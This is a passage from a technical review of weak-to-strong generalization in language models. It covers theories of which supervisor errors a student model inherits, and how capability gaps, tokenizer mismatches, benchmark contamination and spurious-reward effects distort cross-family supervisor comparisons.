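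The result also suggests choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. On two of three molecular datasets, the supervisor chosen this way produced the student with the lowest error. On the third, its student had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best student. This method requires training a student with every candidate supervisor and using true labels to measure each supervisor's error.

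### When errors act like noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers two models that can both do the task well. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and a different sample would have led to different mistakes. Statisticians call this kind of error *variance*, and they use *bias* for error that would remain however many labels the supervisor had.

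Their example is identifying the make of a car from a photograph. The student relies on the logo and the supervisor on the car's design. Because its training labels are noisy, the supervisor learns some false rules about design, but the resulting errors have little to do with logos. The student sees each logo on many cars, mostly with correct labels, so the errors average out. If the student also relied on design, it would see the same wrong labels on the same kinds of design each time, and more data would reinforce the false rules.

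The theory counts the independent directions in each model's features that are relevant to the task. Call these numbers d_s for the student and d_w for the supervisor, and let the overlap be the number of directions they share. (Directions that are only partly aligned count as a fraction.) If the student trains on N weak labels, then:

supervisor's variance = c · d_w

student's variance = c · [overlap + (d_s / N) · (d_w − overlap)]

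The factor c is the same in both lines and depends on the noise and on how many true labels the supervisor had. The student inherits all the variance in the shared directions but only a fraction, d_s / N, in the others. This fraction shrinks as the number of weak labels, N, grows.

Suppose d_s is 100, d_w is 200 and there are 1,000 weak labels. With an overlap of 10, the bracket is 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 29, so the student's variance is 14.5% of the supervisor's. With an overlap of 90, the student's variance is about 50% of the supervisor's. Ten times as many weak labels would reduce these percentages to about 6% and 46%. If bias is negligible, PGR is at least 1 minus the ratio of the student's variance to the supervisor's, so with 1,000 labels it is at least about 0.85 for the smaller overlap and 0.50 for the larger.

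The overlap can't be zero if both models can do the task, because in this linear setting a target that both can represent must lie in the features they share. For example, if a car's logo and its design each reveal its make, the two must be at least partly related. The ideal supervisor would therefore share with the student the features that carry the right answer and as few others as possible.

### Evidence for the noise theory

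In simulations, the measured errors matched the formulas, and PGR was higher when the overlap was smaller. When there was little label noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. The published settings imply that the target had a variance of only about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for the noise in most runs, so the simulations are a better test of how noise passes from one model to another than of how a competent supervisor teaches.

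Dong and colleagues also tested models on estimating people's ages from photographs, classifying coloured digits, and judging the sentiment of phrases from film reviews. The supervisor and student came from different families in each experiment. For the reviews, BERT models supervised an ELECTRA model. On all three datasets, adding random errors to the training labels raised PGR, which supports the theory because the student can remove this kind of error by averaging.

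They also report higher PGR where the overlap was small relative to d_w, but this evidence is weaker because the overlap is hard to measure when the features of two different models have no natural correspondence. For the images, the researchers aligned the features with a random rotation, so the measured overlap depends mainly on how many dimensions each model has. For all five supervisors in the age experiment, the reported overlap is within 0.3 of d_s times d_w divided by the smaller model's number of features. The overlap is about 0.87 times d_w for the two smallest supervisors and about 0.58 times d_w for the other three, so the experiment mostly compares small supervisors with large ones.

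The film-review experiment has a similar problem. The estimated overlap fell from 81 to 9 as the BERT supervisors grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Burns and colleagues found that larger supervisors often lead to higher PGR on language tasks, so size rather than overlap could explain the result.

Dong and colleagues say that the negative correlation Goel and colleagues found agrees with Dong and colleagues' theory. The two findings are compatible, but Dong and colleagues studied features and PGR, while Goel and colleagues studied answers and weak-to-strong gain.

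### A measure that needs no labels

Instead of lining up the features of two models, one can compare what each model can do with the same examples. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe each model by the patterns of answers it can produce across the training examples using its main features. These are the directions in which its internal representations vary most. Their central result concerns the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling model:

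gap to ceiling ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the list of true labels for the n examples the student trains on. P_w keeps the part of a pattern that the supervisor can produce, so I − P_w keeps the part it can't. P_s then keeps only as much of that remaining part as the student can produce. So the gap is what the student would have learned from true labels but cannot learn from this supervisor.

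The formula can hold even if the student fits every weak label exactly, as large networks often can. In one example, the right answer is a number y with a variance of 1. The supervisor has only a noisy feature for y and learns to predict 0.6y plus noise with a variance of 0.24, so its squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a clean feature for y and learns to predict 0.6y. It also memorises the noise in its training labels, but through a very large number of meaningless features that have almost no effect on new examples, so its squared error there is only 0.16.

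Xue and colleagues replace the gap with an upper limit on it that holds for any labels of a given overall size, so they don't need the labels themselves. This limit depends on the norm ‖P_s (I − P_w)‖, which is large when the supervisor misses patterns that the student could produce. They calculated it for 150 small supervisors on molecular tasks and 22 embedding models on ethics questions, and then for language models with full fine-tuning.

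The last experiment, the most relevant here, used Qwen-7B as the student and 28 smaller language models from BLOOM, T5, Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and other families as supervisors. Only one supervisor, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was a Qwen model, so nearly every pair was cross-family. The tasks were SciQ, CosmosQA and judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews.

On all three tasks, the measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error. The researchers tried 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best, but even the worst gave a correlation of about 0.6, so tuning does not explain the correlation. Choosing the best settings requires true labels, although computing the measure does not. Among the smaller supervisors, the measure still predicted the student's error well, while supervisor size predicted it poorly.

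Higher values of the measure correlate with more student errors. All the supervisors taught the same student, so on each task a lower final error also means a larger weak-to-strong gain, though not necessarily a higher PGR. The measure may partly reflect how good the supervisor is, since a more capable model can produce more of the patterns the student needs. The study compares it with measures of model size, but comparing it with the supervisor's own accuracy would be more informative.

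### Should the supervisor be similar or different?

Xue and colleagues seem to favour a supervisor that resembles the student, since its features should cover what the student can represent. Dong and colleagues favour one whose features overlap little with the student's. They disagree because they make different assumptions about why the supervisor makes mistakes. Xue and colleagues assume that it has enough data to make noise in its main features negligible, and that its errors come from what it can't represent. Dong and colleagues assume that it can represent the task well and that its errors come from noise.

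In the car example, suppose that two makes have identical designs, and the supervisor labels every car of either make as the more common one. A student that relies on logos will see the rarer logo with the same wrong label every time, and will learn that label. Using different features from those the supervisor uses would protect the student from errors that the supervisor had picked up by chance from a few mislabelled cars, but not from this error, because it is consistent across every car with the rarer logo.

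The measure is also one-sided. It rises when the supervisor lacks features the student has, but not when the supervisor has extra ones. A supervisor can therefore cover everything the student needs and still be quite different from the student.

When small language models are trained on thousands of mostly correct labels, their errors probably come more from limited ability than from noise, at least on difficult tasks. If so, a supervisor with different features would help little unless it could also do more of the task.

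### Which errors reach the student

Li and Cai combine these ideas in one formula. For a student that learns the closest function it can represent:

student's error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The floor is the student's error when it trains on true labels. If the floor is zero, the analysis reduces to the projection picture. If the floor is higher, the student beats its supervisor only when it filters out an amount of the supervisor's error larger than the floor.

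This explains how, in their example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 can lead to a student error of 3 or 6. One way to get these numbers is to take the supervisors at (1, 2) and (2, 1) from the earlier example and add a floor of 2. The first supervisor's student inherits an error of 1, for a total of 3. The second's inherits 4, for a total of 6, which is worse than the supervisor's own error of 5.

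Accuracy can therefore be misleading when there are several supervisors. Li and Cai show that weighting supervisors to make their combined labels as accurate as possible can be very poor for the student. The weights may nearly exclude a supervisor with large errors that the student would have filtered out, even if its remaining errors are the smallest. Measures that compare raw errors, such as CAPA, also do not separate the errors the student will inherit from those it will filter out.

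Unlabeled data cannot settle in general which errors will get through. In one of their examples, each input contains three coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. A supervisor answers 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. Consider two possible truths:

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

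Training increases the error in the first case and reduces it in the second. But the inputs, the supervisor's answers, and the student's predictions are the same in both, so no measure calculated from them alone, such as how much the supervisor and student agree, can distinguish the two cases.

This is consistent with the results with Qwen-7B, because the measure used there relies on additional assumptions about how the supervisor learned from true labels and only bounds the gap. The missing information can also be small. Choosing the best mixture of k supervisors for a linear student requires estimating at most k − 1 unknown quantities. With two supervisors, that is a single number, and a modest set of true labels might be enough to estimate it.

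### What a linear student leaves out

The main results above assume that the student learns a linear rule on fixed features, or something mathematically close to it. Li and Cai's analysis requires that training on the average of two supervisors' labels give the average of the two students trained on each supervisor's labels separately. This is true when training changes only a final linear layer, with fixed settings, but not in general when it changes all of a language model's parameters.

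Dong et al. and Xue et al. point to evidence that fine-tuning a large pretrained model is often approximately linear. The results with Qwen-7B, which was fully fine-tuned, suggest that the theory can still be informative in practice. But if training changes the features, the student may develop new ones that fit the supervisor's errors. The part of the supervisor's error that the student learns would then depend on how long training lasts. In the original experiments, students did lose accuracy when they trained too long.

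Squared error also differs from accuracy on yes-or-no questions. A student that predicts 0.6y when the answer is y has nonzero squared error, but it always gets the sign right. Charikar and colleagues note that any misfit moves the student in the right direction in their setting, whereas the kind of disagreement may matter in classification. Li and Cai cite later work that extends the misfit result beyond squared loss, although their own theory does not cover other losses.

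The student's starting point matters much more in a nonlinear theory. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the task as finding one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. If pretraining has already brought the student close enough to the correct direction, weak labels can bring it closer still. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

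In this model, the pull towards the truth weakens as the student gets closer, until the supervisor's bias can cancel it. If μ sets the strength of the pull and φ is the largest possible bias, the theory guarantees progress only while the student is more than φ/μ away from the truth. A less biased supervisor can therefore bring the student closer to the truth.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints, saved at different stages of pretraining, from the Pythia and OLMo model families. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors but later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. This supports the claim that the student's pretraining matters, but it is little help in choosing a supervisor. The theory represents the supervisor's influence mainly by a limit on its bias, so it does not distinguish between two supervisors with the same limit but different patterns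 of error.

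## How do capability gaps and tokenizers distort the comparison?

Replacing a supervisor with one from another family usually changes the accuracy of the labels too, which can raise or lower PGR even if the student's accuracy stays the same. Tokenizer differences are a smaller problem because they matter mainly when a student learns from the supervisor's token probabilities, which few weak-to-strong experiments use.

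### One student score, two values of PGR

Suppose a student reaches 84% and the ceiling is 90%. If its supervisor scores 70%, the student has covered 14 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.70. If its supervisor scores 80%, the student has covered 4 of 10 points, so PGR is 0.40. The first supervisor looks much better by PGR, although both produced equally accurate students. The weak-to-strong gain is the same in both cases because it depends on the student's starting accuracy.

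To keep a PGR of 0.70 with the 80% supervisor, the student would have to reach 87%. In general, PGR falls unless each extra point of supervisor accuracy adds at least 1 − PGR points to the student's score.

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Qwen-7B student on SciQ with supervisors of roughly a billion parameters each from five other families. The ceiling was 89.8%. The table lists the supervisors from least to most accurate and gives averages over three runs.

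| Supervisor | Parameters | Supervisor accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4B | 68.5% | 77.5% (PGR 0.42) | 79.3% (PGR 0.51) |
| OPT | 1.3B | 69.9% | 80.7% (PGR 0.54) | 84.1% (PGR 0.71) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8B | 71.7% | 80.8% (PGR 0.50) | 82.8% (PGR 0.61) |
| BLOOM | 1.1B | 72.9% | 82.3% (PGR 0.56) | 84.3% (PGR 0.68) |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 73.1% | 83.2% (PGR 0.60) | 83.8% (PGR 0.64) |

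With plain training, the students rank in the same order of accuracy as their supervisors, so the supervisors' accuracy could explain the ranking without any effect of family. With the confidence loss, BLOOM's student was slightly more accurate than OPT's but had a lower PGR, because BLOOM was itself 3 points more accurate than OPT. Both differences between the students are within the variation between runs. The best supervisor by PGR is TinyLlama with plain training but OPT with the confidence loss.

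PGR can be misleading in the same way when a student has several supervisors. Cui and colleagues also trained the student on all five sets of labels at once and reported the average of the five PGRs. With plain training, this student scored 83.2%, the same as with TinyLlama's labels alone, but its PGR was 0.64 instead of 0.60. PGR rose only because the average includes four supervisors less accurate than TinyLlama.

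### Small gaps magnify errors

An error in the student's score changes PGR by the size of the error divided by the capability gap. A one-point error moves PGR by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points and by 0.1 when it is 10. Errors of this size are common. For a model that scores 84% on 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 1.2 points, though testing all the models on the same questions cancels part of it. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the average gap was 7.1 points, so a one-point error would move PGR by 0.14, and by more on tasks with a smaller gap.

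The second task that Cui and colleagues used, slot filling, shows how noisy PGR can get when the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling is small. In slot filling, a model extracts details such as the name of a restaurant from a request to a home assistant. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near matches. The student, Llama 2 7B, had a ceiling of 0.748, and the OPT supervisor scored 0.665. With plain training, the student's score had a standard deviation of 0.059 over three runs. Dividing by the gap of 0.083 gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 in PGR, around an average of −0.07, so the result is almost no evidence of whether OPT is a good supervisor.

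### Less accurate supervisors can change how training goes

PGR also depends on how the student responds to worse labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* varied a supervisor's accuracy without changing its family by retraining AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps, then had each version supervise the same DINO model. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor fell further behind the ceiling. If the student's score had stayed the same, PGR would have risen, as in the 84% example, so the student must have become considerably less accurate. If the worse labels had come from a different family, readers could easily have mistaken the drop in PGR for a family effect.

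The best length of training can also change with the capability gap. In reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students usually kept improving throughout training when the gap was small. When it was large, they often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the training data. A fixed number of training steps can therefore suit one supervisor better than another.

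### Equal size does not mean equal capability

Matching supervisors by parameter count does not ensure that they are equally capable. In the SciQ table, Pythia has the most parameters and the lowest accuracy, while GPT-2 Large has the fewest and is more accurate than two larger models. Capability also depends on the amount and quality of the training text and on the training method, all of which vary between families and generations.

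Within one model family, capability can differ more between generations than between sizes. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that the chat version of Llama 3 8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, while Llama 2 70B, almost nine times as large, had 16.2%. In the preference-training swap between Qwen and Llama, both supervisors had 3 billion parameters, but the Qwen supervisor scored about 7 points higher.

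A supervisor's rank also depends on the task. Pythia was the least accurate of the five supervisors on SciQ but the best at slot filling. BLOOM was second best on SciQ and worst at slot filling. So supervisors that are well matched on one task may not be on another.

### A fairer comparison

To isolate the effect of family, researchers should match supervisors on their accuracy at the task. They can stop training the better supervisor early, as in the AlexNet experiment, but this may change which errors it makes as well as how many. It is safer to use supervisors of several sizes from each family, plot the student's accuracy against the supervisor's, and compare the families where supervisor accuracy is equal.

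Comparisons between supervisors should use the same student throughout. The student's starting accuracy and ceiling are then the same for every supervisor, so ranking supervisors by the student's final accuracy or by weak-to-strong gain gives the same order. PGR also gives that order if the supervisors are equally accurate. Reporting PGR with the raw scores for the supervisor, the student before and after training, and the ceiling lets readers check whether a difference in PGR comes from the student or the supervisor.

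Each comparison also needs several random seeds for training both the supervisor and the student. In Cui and colleagues' results, the standard deviations of PGR are close to the standard deviations of the student's accuracy divided by the gap. This suggests they trained each supervisor only once, in which case one unlucky run could make a whole family look worse.

Equally accurate supervisors may not be equally useful, since a student may inherit more of one supervisor's errors than another's, as Li and Cai show. Matching supervisors on accuracy can reveal these differences, which unequal accuracy would hide.

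### What the student receives

The tokenizer's effect depends on the form of the supervision. In most yes-or-no experiments, including EleutherAI's, the label is a probability from a classifier head, so the student's vocabulary does not matter. The tokenizer can still affect how well each model processes a question, but the model's accuracy already reflects any such effect.

When the supervisor writes text, the student's tokenizer splits it up again, so the two vocabularies need not match. But the text also carries the supervisor's style and format, which can affect the result. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained Inkling-Small to take turns with a frozen copy of itself in extending a chain of reasoning. They then had it do the same with a larger, stronger model. At each turn, they converted the reasoning to plain text and then to the next model's tokens and reasoning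 format.

On 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the joint procedure raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on its thinking mode. Both models come from other families. The larger Inkling model, from the same family, improved from 78.1% to 81.6% at the best settings. Part of the gain may come from the format, because the joint procedure ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, while a model working alone had to move on to its answer unprompted.

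Token probabilities are the difficult case because a supervisor may assign a probability to a word fragment that is not in the student's vocabulary. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a student on changes in a weaker model's log-probabilities, but both models were from the Qwen2 family, so the problem did not arise. With different tokenizers, researchers need some way to align the two sets of tokens.

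For slot filling, Cui and colleagues used whole words to convert the supervisor's token probabilities into targets for the student. They multiplied the supervisor's probabilities for the pieces of a word to get a probability for the word, then divided this among the student's pieces according to the student's confidence. Suppose the supervisor gives a word's two pieces probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the word gets 0.4. The student splits the word into two different pieces, and its highest token probabilities at those steps are 0.9 and 0.3. The method sets targets of about 0.72 and 0.55, which also multiply to about 0.4. The labels therefore depend partly on the student, and a poor result could come from the conversion as well as from the supervisor.

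There is little sign that the conversion did much harm. On average, the student beat each of the four supervisors that had a different tokenizer with at least one of the two loss functions. The only supervisor it failed to beat with either loss was TinyLlama, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2 and whose tokens therefore already matched the student's.

### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by having small models choose between pieces of text that a large model has written. The large model does not train at all, so this is guidance while it writes, and differs from an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment. The method uses two versions of a small model, one from before preference training and one from after it:

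1. The large model writes several possible continuations, each a few tokens long.
2. Both small models read the text so far with each continuation, using their own tokenizer. The score is the log-probability that the tuned version gives the text minus the log-probability that the untuned version gives it.
3. The search keeps the highest-scoring texts, and the large model continues from those.

The score applies to a whole stretch of text, so the large model's tokenization of it does not matter. An older method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the difference between the small models' log-probabilities to the large model's at each token, so all three models must share a vocabulary.

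In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, guided larger models in writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. The search kept four texts at a time and tried four five-token continuations of each. A separate reward model scored the results.

| Large model | Task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Film reviews | 1.77 | 4.52 |
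| Llama 2 7B | Film reviews | 1.86 | 4.05 |
| GPT-2 XL | Summaries | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | Summaries | 0.65 | 1.61 |

Guidance helped the Llama model on both tasks, though less than it helped GPT-2 XL. The Llama model is also larger and was already better at summaries, so these results cannot show how much of the difference is due to its family or tokenizer.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect. The guides were Zephyr 7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, and its untuned counterpart. Both use the Llama 2 tokenizer but belong to a different family from all the models they guided. On AlpacaEval 2, the two Llama 2 models, which share the guides' tokenizer, gained 3.6 and 2.9 points. Among the models with a different tokenizer, two Llama 3 models gained 4.3 and 3.5 points, and GPT-3.5 gained 4.1. A mismatched tokenizer did not noticeably weaken the guidance,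 although the guided models also differed in ability.

### Distillation between tokenizers

Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, so it runs directly into the tokenizer problem. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, developed a solution for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. Their algorithm moves through both tokenized versions of the answer and finds the shortest chunks that start and end at the same characters. It adds up the teacher's log-probabilities within each chunk and divides the total among the student's tokens:

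target for token i = (teacher's total / student's total) × student's log-probability for token i

Training then makes a token more likely if its target is higher than the student's current log-probability, and less likely if the target is lower. In one example, Qwen splits the number 120 into three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, which add up to a target of about −7.1. Llama treats 120 as a single token and gives it −9.21. The target is about 2.1 higher, so training makes Llama more likely to write 120 there.

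With Qwen3 8B as the teacher, this raised a Llama 3.1 8B student's average on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 35.1 to 40.7. Two earlier cross-tokenizer methods reached only 35.7 and 35.9, but they did not train on the student's own answers, so better alignment may not be the main reason for the difference. A Qwen3 student that shared its teacher's tokenizer gained 5.5 points, compared with the Llama student's 5.6, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the mismatch did not weaken the training. That is plausible, but the Qwen student started at 52.6, and the gains on single benchmarks varied widely. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the Llama student gained 11.6 points and the Qwen student 0.9.

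*ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting a teacher's whole probability distribution to the student's vocabulary can distort it. If the student's vocabulary lacks one of the teacher's tokens, a simple conversion moves that token's probability to the first of the student tokens that spell it out. Converting the probabilities back does not restore the original values. Each unlikely token adds only a little noise, but there are so many that the total is substantial.

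Their remedy is to match only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens and train the student to give all others as little probability as possible. They tested it with a Qwen3 1.7B student on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 20.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions | 22.5 |
| Distillation, teacher with the same tokenizer | 26.7 |
| Earlier methods, three teachers with other tokenizers | 20.6 to 24.5 |
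| ACTD, the same three teachers | 26.9 to 27.8 |

The earlier methods lost most of the benefit of distillation, and some did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. ACTD did slightly better than the teacher with a matching tokenizer, but it also changed the loss function, which may itself have helped. Two of the three mismatched teachers were built on Qwen models, so tokenizers can differ within a family. Models from different families can also share a tokenizer, as Zephyr and Llama 2 do.

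In both distillation studies, the teachers were more capable than the students. The results therefore measure how much mismatched tokenizers hinder distillation, but they provide no evidence that a student can surpass a weaker supervisor from another family.

### Which results could tokenizers affect?

Among the cross-family training results, only those for slot filling depend on converting token probabilities between vocabularies. So a tokenizer mismatch cannot corrupt the yes-or-no labels, including those in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, or the choices between two replies in the harmlessness experiments.

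The students in the mathematics experiments and the preference-training swaps learned from finished text. Differences in style or format could still account for a point or two, especially where another model judged the replies. But for most of the cross-family results, unequal supervisor accuracy is much more likely than the tokenizer to distort the comparison.

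## How do pretraining data and shared ancestry distort the comparison?

Differences in pretraining data can look like effects of model family. A student may have seen the test questions, read the same web pages as its supervisor, or learned from another family's outputs. Any of these can change the strong ceiling, how the student responds to weak labels, or how similar its errors are to the supervisor's. The problem is worst when researchers compare different students. When two supervisors teach the same student, its prior knowledge is the same, so much of the distortion cancels out.

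### When a model has already seen the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, varies greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, and the other three reproduced none. On GSM8K, the figures were 80% for ERNIE and at most about 5% for the others.

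ERNIE had the highest average score of the four (85.2), but the lowest (68.6) when the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong. That adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway. But the test also misses items that a model remembers but does not recite. The cross-family experiments use none of these four models, but they do use OpenBookQA and GSM8K.

Contamination can also stay hidden until fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the early part of this data included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming problems. That version's scores jumped at first, but its advantage had almost disappeared by the end of this training. Fine-tuning on clean training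 questions restored the advantage, and in nearly every case the contaminated model scored over 2 points higher than the clean one. It did no better on similar questions that were not in its training data, so the advantage came from memorizing the test rather than improving at the task.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the initial student could therefore show no sign of contamination even if the trained student and the ceiling model benefited from it. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling 84%, for a PGR of 0.57. If memorized test items add 4 points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 0.67. If they add 4 points only to the ceiling, because the weak labels are too noisy to elicit the memorized answers, PGR falls to 0.44. Kocyigit and Yildirim also found that larger fine-tuned models benefited more from contamination, so a student may benefit more than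 a smaller supervisor trained on the same questions.

A few exposures may not matter much. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times. The effect grew with repetition and faded with later training, but was still detectable for the questions that appeared 144 times.

### Text that both models have read

Models can also get indirect help from training on web pages that a benchmark drew on. Part of HellaSwag comes from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, suggests that many WikiHow pages are in web crawls and that developers' filtering choices determine how often each model sees them. Models that do well on HellaSwag tend to do much better on its WikiHow items than on the rest. The gap could come from leakage, but larger models may simply be better at that kind of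 question.

Overlap in pretraining data affects how similar two models' errors are, as well as how accurate the models are. Suppose two models have each memorised a fifth of the items in a test and get 70% of the rest right, with unrelated errors. Both score 76%. Their error consistency is about 0.08 if they memorised the same fifth and about −0.02 if they memorised different fifths. That difference of 0.1 is small, but supervisors on a single task also differ only slightly in similarity. A common false claim on the web could also make two models more alike, by giving them the same wrong answers.

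### Improvement from random rewards

Model families can also respond very differently to the same training signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several solutions to each problem, each solution earns a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Normally, a solution earns a 1 if its answer is right. The researchers compared this rule with four others, including one that assigned rewards at random.

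The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 points |

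Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. Models from the same family usually responded alike, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data. In their tests, two published methods for training with little supervision worked on Qwen models but often failed on others, so the researchers advise testing such methods on several families.

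Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the Qwen model must have improved by making better use of what it had already learned. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. The habit does not help every model. When the researchers made models start their solutions by saying they would use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost about 22.

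Shao and colleagues cite clipping to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Clipping limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so tokens that are already likely have more room to rise.

### Contamination or habits from pretraining?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gain to contamination. When they showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. They also generated new arithmetic problems requiring long calculations, on which accurate rewards brought steady improvement but random ones did not. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory explains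 the whole gain, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Some of the gain may also come from a poor starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the standard chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to that score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform the same model before that training with ordinary prompting.

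*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) challenges the contamination explanation by reporting that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another company. Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation too, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, possibly contaminated, did not make similar gains. They conclude that random rewards help models that are already strong on the problems. Their results suggest that contamination alone does not produce the effect, but it may still be necessary, because both DeepSeek-R1 and the original Llama model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

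*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers in Qwen that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model had never seen but had become better at solving.

The best evidence that contamination is not the full explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used newly generated problems. It compared two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of main pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected, partly task-focused text. Both trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards. With one set of solutions, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier one 2.9. With another set, the gains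 were 4.5 and 0.6.

The two checkpoints have the same name, size and architecture, so the difference comes from the extra training. Text similar to the test problems could have prepared the later checkpoint for them, but the checkpoint could not have memorised the answers. If 5 billion tokens can change a model's response this much, two students from different families could easily respond differently to the same supervisor.

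### Students that learned from another family

A model's family name can also hide shared ancestry, as with Chen and colleagues' Llama model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1. It improved under random rewards, while ordinary Llama models usually got worse. But it was also much better at mathematics to begin with, so we can't tell whether the source of its training data mattered or only its ability.

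In a weak-to-strong experiment, this model would count as a Llama student. Pairing it with a DeepSeek supervisor would therefore count as cross-family, even though the student had already learned from the supervisor's family. The student might share more of the supervisor's errors or learn its labels more easily. A teacher that has memorised a benchmark could also pass on some of the answers. Checking only whether two models have the same developer isn't enough to avoid these problems. Phi-2 also learned partly from synthetic text, and its students followed it unusually closely.

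### A control for each student

If random rewards can add 21 points, comparing scores before and after training does not show how much the supervisor contributed. Each student needs a control run with the same questions, training length and settings, but without the supervisor's information.

The right control depends on the task. In preference training, researchers can choose the preferred reply at random. For yes-or-no questions, they can shuffle the supervisor's labels, which keeps the proportion of each answer but breaks the link to the questions. Training on shuffled labels would probably produce little improvement, because a random "yes" carries no information about the question, whereas random rewards are applied to solutions the model wrote itself. A more demanding control is to train the student on its own initial predictions. This control is especially relevant to Goel and colleagues'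 experiment, because the confidence loss already trains students partly on their own answers.

Suppose a Qwen student gains 10 points from weak labels and 7 from the control, while a Llama student gains 6 from weak labels and 1 from the control. Qwen has the larger total gain, but the supervisor's labels added 3 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama. This subtraction is only approximate when a student is close to its ceiling. Cross-family studies have generally not reported such controls.

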